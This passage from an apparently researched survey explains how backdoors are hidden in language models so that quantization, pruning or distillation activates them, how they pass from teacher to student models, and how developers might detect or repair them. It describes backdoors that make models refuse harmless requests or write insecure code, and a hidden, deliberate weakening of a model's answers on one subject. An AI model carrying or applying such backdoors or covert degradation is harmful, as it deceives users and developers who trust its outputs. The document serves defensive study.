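All of Li and colleagues' federated experiments use small classifiers, whereas Gboard's model predicts the next word. Its makers pretrain it on synthetic text, then train it on what people type. A backdoor in that model would have to survive the later training without poisoned merging to restore it. The backdoor in the first paper did so on text, but this line of work has not tested whether one could survive in a model that writes text and is trained across far more than 100 clients.

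## Can compressing a model switch on a hidden backdoor?

Developers can also build a small model by compressing a large one. They expect compression to leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged, so they often test the full-size model and then run the compressed one. An attacker can therefore publish a model that behaves well at full size but misbehaves once someone compresses it. Compression then acts as the trigger, or part of it, much as fine-tuning did in Gloaguen and colleagues' attack.

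### Why rounding can hide a backdoor

Quantization in its simplest form rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step size s:

Q(w) = s × round(w/s)

With a step size of s = 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 is rounded to 0.3. Many full-precision models therefore compress to the same model, so a harmless model and a harmful one can have the same compressed version.

Suppose that the word "teacup" brings ten weights into play in a review classifier, and that a complaint comes out as positive if they add up to more than 2.8. (These numbers are invented.)

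| Model | Each of the ten weights | Total | Complaint with "teacup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, full precision | 0.26 | 2.6 | Negative |
| B, full precision | 0.34 | 3.4 | Positive |
| A or B, quantized | 0.30 | 3.0 | Positive |

Someone who tests model A at full precision finds no backdoor, but quantizing it produces the same backdoored model as quantizing B.

Rounding normally does little harm because it raises weights about as often as it lowers them, so most of the errors cancel. With a rounding step of s = 0.1, a typical error is about 0.03, and 10,000 random errors add up to only about 3. If an attacker arranges for all the errors to have the same sign, they can add up to 500. Coarser rounding allows the attacker larger errors. For weights between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits.

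Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) that two models with the same compressed version can behave differently. A network's outputs change smoothly as its weights change, so moving one weight within its rounding interval can alter the outputs without changing the compressed model.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2021 Hong and colleagues showed that quantization could activate a backdoor in an image classifier, and Tian and colleagues did the same with pruning. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, repeated both experiments. Their backdoors worked only when the model was compressed and the picture had a white square in the corner.

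On CIFAR-10, quantizing an AlexNet classifier from 32 bits to 8 raised attack success from 14.8% to 91.8% and lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 82.2%. Without a backdoor, the success rate would be about 10%, because a tenth of the pictures belong to the attacker's class. For a VGG16 classifier, attack success was 12.8% at 8 bits and reached 90.3% only at 4 bits, where accuracy was 83.9%, down from 86.5%.

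Egashira and colleagues applied the attack to language models in 2024. Their compressed models misbehaved on ordinary prompts, without a trigger. This makes the attack more harmful but also easier to find, because anyone who tests the compressed model can see the behaviour. Testing a compressed image classifier would reveal the backdoor only if the tester happened to add the white square.

The 2024 attack worked only on simple methods that round each weight by a fixed rule. The methods most people use for GGUF files instead choose the step size for each block of weights by searching for the smallest rounding error, so changing one weight can affect how the others round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that an attacker needs only a good estimate of the rounding. They tested three language models and nine GGUF formats. The gap in attack success between the compressed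 and full-precision models reached 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. Since other people usually make the GGUF files, someone with no bad intentions can activate the backdoor and pass it on.

Dardini and colleagues tried the attack on two translation models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters. They wanted the compressed models to swap words for friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. The table also gives BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation that runs from 0 to 100:

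| Model and precision | Friend-or-enemy words swapped | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB, full (16 bits) | 0.0% | 22.9 |
| NLLB, 8 bits | 56.0% | 17.3 |
| NLLB, 4 bits (NF4) | 82.3% | 17.2 |
| M2M100, full (16 bits) | 0.0% | 33.4 |
| M2M100, 8 bits | 83.3% | 27.1 |
| M2M100, 4 bits (NF4) | 85.0% | 31.3 |

The attack was less stealthy than the zeros suggest. Dardini and colleagues say it also lowered the full-precision models' scores by 5 to 6 BLEU points, which a strict acceptance test might catch. They generated the messages from templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be in real radio traffic.

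They also prepared two language models with about 1 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, so that compressing them would give their summaries of political texts a right-wing slant. On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier measured shifts of 0.29 to 0.33 for Llama and 0.22 to 0.24 for Gemma. The full-precision models had last been trained on left-wing texts, so the shifts did not start from neutral. Accuracy on political and legal questions fell by 1 to 6 points.

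### Backdoors that pruning uncovers

Pruning usually removes the weights closest to zero, and an attacker can use those weights to hide a backdoor. Suppose the word "teacup" raises a review's score by 7 through one large weight and lowers it by 7 through 70 small weights of −0.1 each. The word has no effect in the full model, but pruning deletes the small weights, so "teacup" then raises the score by 7.

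In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the three pruning methods built into vLLM, a popular program for running language models. After pruning, the attack's success rate reached 95.7% for making models comply with harmful requests, 98.7% for making them refuse harmless ones and 99.5% for making them insert a chosen word. They left out one setting, removing half the weights by size alone, because it ruins even clean models and few people would use it.

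Some hardware runs faster if the zeros follow a regular pattern. In 2:4 sparsity, the software keeps the two largest of every four neighbouring weights, ignoring their signs, so (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, −0.6) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.6). NVIDIA's chips can run such a model up to twice as fast. The software can also reorder the weights first to keep more of the large ones, and this changes which weights it removes.

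Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Until Sparse*, designed a backdoor for this method and compared it with Tian and colleagues' older attack. They used ten image classifiers, and triggers such as a white patch. These are the averages, with accuracy on clean images in brackets:

| Attack | Before pruning | After 2:4 pruning | After reordering and 2:4 pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack | 1.4% (92.7%) | 99.4% (92.4%) | 67.9% (91.1%) |
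| New attack, basic version | 3.7% (92.5%) | 99.9% (93.4%) | 99.3% (93.4%) |
| New attack, stricter version | 4.1% (92.0%) | 99.9% (92.9%) | 99.9% (92.9%) |

Reordering weakened the older attack considerably, cutting its success rate to 29.9% in one classifier. In the stricter version of the new attack, every weight due for removal is smaller than the weights that should stay in its row. Guo and colleagues prove that reordering then makes no difference, so the user gets exactly the pruned model that the attacker prepared and tested. When they fine-tuned the pruned models on clean images, attack success stayed above 99%. Pruning also raised accuracy slightly, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the backdoor.

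### How much compression does it take?

Light compression moves the weights only a little, and a small enough move can't change a classifier's answer. Evans and Tanner worked out how small. Let the margin γ be the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits. Let ‖Δθ‖ be the size of the change in the weights, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and let L be the most that the logits can move per unit of that change. The answer can change only if

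γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

In one example, a ResNet18 classifier had a margin of 2.55 on a picture, and L was about 564. Pruning 10% of the weights gave a change of 0.0020, so the right-hand side was about 1.6, which is below the margin, and the answer couldn't change. Pruning 17% gave a change of 0.0914 and a right-hand side of about 73, so the answer could change, and it did.

At 16% the right-hand side was already about 58, yet the answer stayed the same, so the inequality is very conservative. It is also not a strict guarantee here, because Evans and Tanner estimated L from the weights at each pruning level, and a guarantee needs a value of L that holds for all the weights in between.

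They then measured how much pruning activated backdoors in practice. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | Unpruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 50% pruned | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy, 50% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.8% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 83.3% | 81.0% |
| VGG16 | 12.2% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| ResNet18 | 12.1% | 41.3% | 96.1% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 93.1% |
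| MobileNetV2 | 13.3% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 95.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |

On a harder set of pictures with 200 classes, 10% pruning was enough for every classifier except MobileNetV2, which again needed 50%. Evans and Tanner conclude that most architectures need about 10% pruning for reliable activation. In RoBERTa, a language model that answered questions about a text, 5% pruning raised attack success from 1.0% to 99.7% and left accuracy at 76.3%.

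These thresholds partly reflect the design of the experiment. The researchers trained the image classifiers to misbehave at pruning levels of 10%, 20% and 50%, and RoBERTa at 5% and 10%, and didn't report lower levels. The results show that light pruning can be enough to activate the backdoor, but not that 10% is a minimum or that RoBERTa is more vulnerable than an image classifier.

The attack was much cruder on Phi-2, a larger language model. It already succeeded 32% of the time before pruning. Removing 20% of the weights raised the success rate to over 99% but cut accuracy from 90.0% to 64.5%, while a comparison model with an ordinary backdoor lost only 2.5 percentage points. A developer would probably reject the pruned model for its poor answers. Egashira and colleagues' results on larger models suggest that this is a weakness of the method used here, not of pruning attacks on language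 models in general.

Evans and Tanner also activated backdoors with low-rank approximation, which replaces a layer's table of weights with a simpler one that takes fewer numbers to store. Mildly compressing VGG16's last layer this way raised attack success from 10.1% to 96.2% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Ordinary backdoors under compression

An ordinary backdoor already works at full size, so a test with the right trigger would find it there. Compression matters only if it removes the backdoor, and it usually doesn't remove backdoors that come from training. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested two backdoored models and found that attack success stayed above 90% at every precision and above 99% at 8 bits, although detectors did worse on the compressed versions. We would expect the attacks to survive if training gives triggered inputs a large margin. In the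 original review classifier, for example, "teacup" had a score of +7, which stays the same when rounded to the nearest 0.1.

The comparison models in Evans and Tanner's quantization experiments also had ordinary backdoors, which succeeded 78% to 100% of the time at 4 bits. But the researchers had trained these models to misbehave at every precision, so the results are weaker evidence that a backdoor survives quantization without such training.

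Backdoors that AI agents write directly into the weights seem far more fragile. Dabholkar and colleagues quantized six of their edited vision-language models and tested each on 50 samples. The backdoor still worked in two at 4 bits and in one at 8 bits. Most of the others broke down on clean inputs too. At 8 bits, one document reader matched the unedited model, quantized the same way, on only 2% of clean inputs.

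A likely reason is that the edits left a few weights unusually large. Quantization often sets the step size from the largest weight in a group, so one very large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. The 8-bit method uses larger groups, which would explain why it did more damage than the 4-bit one.

Quantization sometimes removes a backdoor without ruining the model, but it isn't a reliable defense. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that it either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model. In their own results, however, one edited screening model lost its backdoor when quantized to 4 bits and still agreed with the unedited model on 98% of clean inputs.

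### What the attacker must know

An attacker who publishes a model can't choose how other people will compress it, so Dardini and colleagues prepared models for one 8-bit method and then compressed them with others. NLLB swapped 84.0% of the friend-or-enemy words under the method it was prepared for, 46.3% under NF4 and 5.1% under FP4. NF4 and FP4 are both 4-bit formats but space their possible values differently, so the number of bits doesn't determine whether the attack carries over. M2M100's rate fell from 86.4% to about 6% under both formats.

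The slant in the political models mostly did not carry over. On a measure where 1 is neutral and higher numbers mean a right-wing slant, Llama scored 1.29 under the 8-bit method and 0.88 under NF4, so the right-wing slant had disappeared. Dividing the second score by the first gives 68%, but that is not the share of the attack that survived, because a neutral model scores 1 rather than 0.

These results are rough, since each comes from a single run and NLLB's 8-bit figure was 56% in the main experiment but 84% in this one. Dardini and colleagues also list a third 4-bit method, INT4, but its results match those for FP4 in all four models, so the two are probably the same method. A change to the attacker's training raised NLLB's NF4 figure from 46.3% to 71.8%, but M2M100's only from 5.5% to 7.3%.

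The test also assumes that the attacker prepares for only one method, but an attacker has little reason to stop at one. Egashira and colleagues covered nine GGUF formats with one model, and their pruning attack did not require them to know which of vLLM's three methods the user would pick, how many weights he would remove or what sample data he would use. The pruning attack worked because the three methods mostly rank the same weights as least important.

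*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) says that attackers typically design for known quantization methods, and *ReQOR* (2026) likewise assumes that they target widely used formats without controlling how anyone deploys the model. This doesn't restrict attackers much. *AGENTQ* (2026), which extends the attack to agents that use tools, points out that common software lets users load a model in 4-bit or 8-bit form with a single setting, so a few defaults cover many users. An unusual method gives a developer some protection, though NLLB's 46.3% shows that it can fail.

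Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, avoid the guessing by tampering with the quantization software instead of the model. They argue that earlier attacks are fragile because a small change in the quantization method can disable them. This fits Dardini and colleagues' results better than it fits the GGUF results. They also say earlier attackers had to control both training and quantization, but in the attacks on published language models, someone else quantizes the model.

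In their own attack, the altered software uses the user's small set of sample data to decide whether to round certain weights up or down. The attack success rate was close to 100% in most tests. With VGG16 it was 100%, and accuracy fell by 0.8%. The full-precision model stays clean, so no test of it could find the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model in advance, but must get the code into a tool or service that the developer uses.

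## Could these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

In most experiments, researchers give the attacker the access he needs. Outside the laboratory he has to get it himself, and how hard that is depends on the route. He also needs other people to build small models from the large one he has compromised. This condition is easier to meet, because so many developers build small models this way.

### How much developers depend on other people's models

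Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones for customers, as Anthropic noted in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Such a laboratory controls both teacher and student, so outsiders have few ways to attack. But many developers distil someone else's models. Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the three, MiniMax, made over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a fault in it could have entered MiniMax's training data almost at once.

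In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American companies' models. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3. The details aren't all reliable. The agencies date this work to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

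China rejects the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Sources also disagree about how much the students gained. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. Fedasiuk's *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026) argues that R1's efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, though it also describes distillation as a standard method at every AI laboratory. American companies may also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware repeats a newspaper's claim that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

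These dependencies form chains. DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. If the agencies are right about R1, a developer who fine-tunes one of these small models is also building on the outputs of American models, probably without knowing which ones.

### What the attacker would need

| Route | What the attacker needs | What helps him | What stands in his way |
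|---|---|---|---|
| A published model, adapter or quantized file | Users who choose his upload | Anyone can upload, and users often trust download counts | Competition from well-known makers |
| Hidden instructions | A position between the user and the model, or control of the chat template | Users rarely see the full prompt | The instructions work only while people use that service or file |
| Scraped text | Pages that a developer will collect and keep | Anyone can publish on the web | Filters, and the number of pages required |
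| Distillation | A compromised teacher and a good guess at the developer's prompts | Developers reuse public collections of prompts | Many backdoors don't pass to the student |

The second route looks more realistic now than when Li, Tang and Ye described a malicious third party between the user and the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so companies there buy it from resellers. Anthropic found one reseller's network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such a reseller passes on the customer's prompts and returns the answers, so it could add an instruction to the prompts or edit the answers. A customer who can't buy from Anthropic directly would have trouble checking. Tom's Hardware reports that companies also buy logs of other people's conversations with these models. A seller could alter those too. Neither kind of tampering requires breaking into anything,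 but there seems to be no public report of anyone doing either.

Attackers would probably find it harder to guess a developer's prompts than the experiments suggest. De Muri and colleagues expected developers to reuse a few public collections, as researchers do with Alpaca, but companies may not. Anthropic describes a commercial distiller sending tens of thousands of variations on a prompt about data analysis, written to draw out one skill. An outsider would be very unlikely to predict those prompts, but the teacher's owner or a reseller can read them.

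The size of these campaigns could also help an attacker. If one in 10,000 of MiniMax's 13 million prompts contained a trigger, the student would train on 1,300 triggered examples. That share is tiny, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples usually matters more than their share of the data. Nobody has published a test of inheritance at this scale, so it is hard to say whether 1,300 would be enough.

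### What has happened so far

Reports of "poisoned models" often concern ordinary malware. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face whose files could run malicious code on a user's computer. That code isn't part of the models' weights, so a student trained on their answers wouldn't inherit it.

In the best-known case of altered weights on a public site, the company Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, in 2023 to give a false answer about the first man on the Moon, and uploaded it under a name very close to that of the original makers. This was a demonstration, so it shows that such an upload is possible, but not that criminals have used one.

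Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, lists four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning:

- In 2016, users changed the behaviour of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it.
- In 2018, a study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner.
- In 2023, work on Wikipedia and LAION, a large collection of images and captions, showed how an outsider could get chosen content into widely used training data.
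- The Pravda network, which has links to Russia, placed manipulated content on the web and in several language editions of Wikipedia.

The second and third were research, so they show only what an attacker could do. Tay was a real incident, but its users manipulated it openly and without a trigger. The Pravda network comes closest to the attacks in the experiments, because an outsider put text where developers collect it. But Hershkovitz writes only that the content "may later be scraped" into training data or reach users through a model's search tools, and search would affect answers without changing any weights. I am therefore wary of his conclusion that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", at least for backdoors.

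None of these cases shows a backdoor passing from a large model to a small one, and there seems to be no publicly documented case of it outside research. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because confirming a case would be difficult and few developers have a reason to try. Someone would have to find the trigger in the small model, trace the behaviour to a particular teacher, and rule out the developer's own data as the source.

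The closest thing to a public claim that models have inherited backdoors outside the laboratory concerns watermarks, which are signs that a model's owner hides in its outputs to identify copies. Fedasiuk reports that in July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Some watermarks are technically backdoors, with a secret trigger that student models inherit, while others are statistical patterns in word choice. We can't count this as a case of an inherited backdoor without knowing which kind Bessent meant and how the government tested for it.

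### The sceptical argument

In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue that research on poisoning has paid too little attention to whether the attacks are practical. They make two main objections.

One obstacle is access to the training data. Most of the reviewed attacks assume that the attacker can add or change some of it, but developers rarely disclose what they train on, and they clean it. Meta, for example, filtered the web text for its Llama models for safety and quality, and its staff supervised the creation of the post-training data. Companies that adapt a model later tend to use small datasets of their own, which are easier to check, and their internal databases often have access controls and encryption.

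The second objection is that attackers lose control after their data goes in. They may poison one stage of training without knowing what data or methods the developer will use in the next. In experiments cited by He and colleagues, poison from instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good answers) lost its effect when developers then trained the model on human preferences. Good examples in the prompt can weaken any effect that remains.

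They don't rule out poisoning. They call for research on more realistic attacks, and name web crawling and the stored memories of AI agents as plausible ways to introduce poisoned data.

The later experiments partly support the point about web crawling. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in pretraining with 250 documents. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that made a medical model's answers worse by poisoning as little as 0.001% of tokens. In a training run of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or roughly 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. An attacker could write that much text in an afternoon with a language model, but getting developers to collect it would be harder because it would take so many web pages. The researchers also put the poison straight into the training data, so their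 experiments don't show how much of it a commercial developer's filters would remove.

The objection about later stages has held up better than one might expect. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean post-training, but 250 documents were too few for it. In Cui and colleagues' tests, clean fine-tuning nearly removed the effects of plain poisoning, but not a trigger designed to survive. Distillation removed most of the older backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested.

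Where the argument fails, in my view of the evidence, is on who needs access to what.

Keeping training data private makes it hard for an attacker to insert examples into it. An attacker who publishes a compromised model doesn't need access to that data, because developers who fine-tune, compress or distil the model bring the backdoor into their own work. The same is true of a reseller who edits a model's answers. These attackers fully control the model or its outputs, but finding users is difficult.

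An attacker who wants to put a particular backdoor in a particular company's small model still faces most of the obstacles that He and colleagues describe. The task is much easier for attackers who don't care whose model they backdoor.

### Owners who spoil their own outputs

The owner of a large model controls its weights and answers and sees the prompts, all of which an outside attacker lacks. The owner may also have a motive to plant a backdoor, because competitors can copy the model by training on its output. The industry's Frontier Model Forum, in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), distinguishes such copying from distillation that the owner has authorised.

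One defence is to keep the model's written reasoning correct for readers but make it bad for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this as the model writes. It uses a stand-in student to estimate how much each possible next token would help a copy learn, then lowers the logits of the helpful ones. In an invented example, two words fit almost equally well, with logits of 2.0 and 1.5, so the teacher picks the first 62% of the time. If the first would teach a student more and the method lowers its logit by 1.5, the teacher picks it only 27% of the time. A word that makes no sense in the sentence still has a very low logit, so the teacher should rarely choose it.

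In practice, such methods make the text worse. Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, points out that they often leave broken syntax and chains of repetition, which a distiller can detect and filter out. His own version alters only the sentences that most influence the model's answer. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes models that keep their scores because they still give the right final answer, even though the reasoning before it has become hard to follow for everyone who reads it, including paying customers.

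Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, instead let the teacher answer normally and had a second language model rewrite the reasoning. Writing A for accuracy on test questions, they wanted

A(student of original answers) − A(student of rewritten answers) > δ

A(teacher) − A(teacher after rewriting) ≤ ε

with δ large and ε small. Their best method cut students' accuracy on maths problems by up to 61.3%, leaving it below 20%. Stronger students lost more than weaker ones. Paraphrasing the reasoning before training made the damage worse.

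The teacher's own accuracy rose by about 3% on one set of problems and 22% on another because the rewriting model, which had 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, corrected its mistakes. A company protecting its best model could not expect the same gain, because it has no stronger model to do the rewriting. Ma and colleagues also assumed that the distiller copies a single teacher. If DeepSeek really used 12, one spoiled teacher would do less harm, and DeepSeek could drop it after a test. The US agencies say that Chinese distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

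Poisoning a student with spoiled reasoning uses no trigger and makes the student worse at everything it was supposed to learn. The developer will probably notice the problem, even without knowing its cause.

### Watermarks that work like backdoors

Ma and colleagues created a watermark meant to go unnoticed by having the rewriting model add a secret association between a trigger and a response to 10% of the teacher's answers. Students trained on the text learned the association, and the teacher's owner could then identify them by asking about the trigger. The watermark is a backdoor that passes from teacher to student through text alone. It works where most other backdoors failed because the owner writes the trigger into the answers instead of waiting for it to appear in a prompt.

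They compared it with the inserted text of Liang and colleagues' Virus Infection Attack, here put to use as a watermark. The table shows how often the owner detected a copy after sending it 5 or 20 prompts:

| Student | Rewritten, 5 prompts | Rewritten, 20 prompts | Inserted text, 5 prompts | Inserted text, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 99% | 27% | 52% |
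| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

Both methods flagged an innocent model at most 2% of the time, whereas an older watermark based on synonyms did so in at least 76% of trials.

The detection rates don't mean that the backdoor is equally reliable. If a student gives the marked response to a share p of triggered prompts, and one such response counts as detection, the chance of detecting it in K independent prompts is

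1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If the backdoor has an independent 15% chance of working on each prompt, the chance that it works at least once is 56% for 5 prompts and 96% for 20, close to the figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. An owner who only wants evidence of copying can therefore use a backdoor that usually fails, but an attacker who wants one particular user to get a harmful answer needs a more reliable one.

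The watermark survived three attempts to remove it: paraphrasing, a method designed to scrub statistical watermarks, and a filter that deleted the text around every equals sign. All three lowered the student's accuracy, as expected for the filter, since the subject was maths.

The response in these tests was harmless, but Ma and colleagues note that the trigger and the response can in principle be anything. Whatever an owner chose would also reach people who had copied nothing, because many of the accused companies publish their models' weights. Fedasiuk writes that China's open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads. Even if the true share is much lower, many developers would inherit the mark.

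### What companies say they do

In February 2026 Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers, but it didn't say how. The NSA, CISA and FBI were more explicit in September, when they advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers.

Companies have since described defenses that mostly withhold text. In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, these methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning and block networks of resellers, and they wrongly flag less than 0.1% of legitimate use. OpenAI described similar protections in *Combatting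 adversarial distillation*. In its own automated tests, attackers recovered a model's hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time with the old safeguards and 0.2% with the new ones. Hiding the reasoning leaves a student model with less text and fewer faults to copy, but the visible answers can still carry an advert or a backdoor.

Anthropic briefly announced a hidden change to a model's behaviour, for a different purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system card said the model would be less effective on requests about building frontier language models, and that users wouldn't see this happening. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which lists altered prompts, steering vectors and small amounts of fine-tuning as possible methods. The safeguards against distillation were separate and visible, although some reports describe the hidden change as one of them.

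After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said that such measures would be visible in future, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5*. In a revision note dated two days after the release, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the earlier safeguards as an initial version. If the safeguards had stayed hidden, a developer who trained a small model on Fable 5's answers on that subject would have been using deliberately weakened work, with no sign of this in the text.

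## What can a developer of a small model check and do?

### Before training

A developer has the most control before training, when they can still choose the large model, the prompts and the method. Downloading a model from its original maker avoids copies that a stranger has tampered with, but someone may still have poisoned the maker's own training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a malware scan can't rule out a backdoor either, because a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code.

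A clean teacher doesn't protect a student from poisoned data, as Ma showed with images, so the developer has to check the prompts too. Removing every triggered prompt stopped a rare trigger from working in all of the model families Sumit and colleagues tested, but they already knew which prompts to remove. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tried ready-made security scanners on 100 prompts per trigger. The scanners almost never flagged prompts with an ordinary word inserted as the trigger. Some of them are designed to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, which an extra adjective doesn't do. A gibberish detector did better when the trigger was a look-alike letter from another alphabet, flagging 70% of those prompts.

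Training on the teacher's text instead of its logits is an easy precaution. Mansurov and colleagues' text-trained students inherited almost none of the refusal backdoor and did no worse at school science questions, averaging 75.9% compared with 75.2% for students trained on logits. But text still passes on whatever the teacher writes openly, such as adverts, and it can pass on a backdoor if the prompts contain the trigger.

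Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's helps mainly against subliminal learning through number lists, because that effect is usually weak between unrelated models. It helps much less against other faults. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, and the hidden preferences in Phantom Transfer passed between different companies' models and got through the data filters.

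The developer should keep a copy of the small model as it was before distillation, because several of the later checks require it.

### During training

Li and colleagues' tutorial describes two ways to stop a model from learning a trigger that is already in its data. One is moderate fitting, which assumes that a pretrained language model learns general features first and minor ones, including triggers, later. The developer tries to keep the model in the early stage by limiting its capacity, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. On the shop's reviews, a model trained this way might learn common words like "broken" well and the rare word "teacup" hardly at all.

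The other defence adds a honeypot, a classifier that works from the model's lower layers. It absorbs the trigger early in training, which leaves the main classifier to learn from the legitimate content. Li and colleagues report that this greatly reduced attack success for triggers based on words, grammar and writing style, while accuracy on ordinary text stayed high. (Tang, one of the tutorial's presenters, helped to develop it.)

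The two defences rest on nearly opposite assumptions about when a model learns a trigger. Both assumptions may be right, since the honeypot uses only the lower layers. But *Quantization Blindspots* mentions a defence for image classifiers, Anti-Backdoor Learning, that relies on models learning poisoned samples faster than clean ones. If that happens in a developer's own model, stopping early would preserve the backdoor and lose some of the useful training.

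Both methods come from the time when language models were mostly text classifiers, and more recent distillation experiments give mixed evidence for moderate fitting. When De Muri and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, their student inherited far more of the backdoor, which is consistent with the theory. However, Sumit and colleagues trained their students for only two passes over the data, at a low learning rate of 0.00001, and 150 examples were still enough for most of them to learn a trigger placed at the end of prompts. With much gentler training, a developer couldn't expect the student to learn its task.

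*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes other training methods that work on the same principle as the honeypot. They treat a trigger as a shortcut, a simple feature that predicts the answer suspiciously well, and train the model not to rely on it. These methods should suit a trigger like "teacup", but they seem much less suited to adverts that appear in most of a teacher's review summaries, because there the poison is the normal pattern in the data.

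For on-policy distillation, Fu and colleagues propose weakening the teacher's signal directly. In one test, averaging the teacher's predictions for triggered and clean versions of a prompt almost removed the backdoor. In another, swapping the two predictions in half of the pairs weakened the backdoor and sometimes reversed it. So the student needs a consistent link between the trigger and the teacher's change of behaviour to learn the backdoor. Both tests used matched pairs of prompts, which a developer can make only if they know the trigger, so Fu and colleagues designed a separate training method to suppress the same signal.

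### Repairing a model

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the model on clean data. This often removes a careless attacker's backdoor, but not one built to survive fine-tuning. A failed repair can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training had this effect on Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors.

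Merging takes less computation. Liu and colleagues describe methods that mix a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model from the same pretrained source, with little or no further training. Suppose the shop's poisoned classifier differs from a clean one only in its score for "teacup", which is +7 instead of 0. An equal mix gives the word +3.5, so a complaint that would total −3 without the word's contribution rises to +0.5 and is still classified as positive. With 70% clean weights, the word's score is +2.1 and the complaint stays negative. In a real model, the clean weights would also dilute anything useful the suspect model had learned.

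Lin (2026) describes another repair, called Locphylax. The defender plants additional backdoors with known triggers, which brings the model's internal representations of backdoors closer together. The defender then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers again. Average attack success fell to 4.41% across several benchmarks, and ordinary performance stayed within 0.5% of the original.

Distillation can also serve as a repair, which sounds odd after so many experiments in which it spread backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses it on models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. The teacher is a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and the student starts as another copy. For each prompt x, the teacher reads only x, while the student reads x both with and without the trigger. Writing D for the distance between two sets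 of predictions, the student minimises

D(teacher on x, student on x with trigger) + β · D(teacher on x, student on x)

The first term trains the student to ignore the trigger. The second, with β set to 1, preserves the student's ordinary behaviour. A poisoned teacher is good enough because it rarely produces bad outputs when the trigger is absent.

But the defender must find the trigger first. If both copies read only clean prompts, they would agree from the start, the loss would be zero, and training would change nothing. Whether distillation spreads a backdoor or removes one thus depends on the student's starting weights and on what each model reads:

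| Student starts from | Student reads | Teacher reads | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
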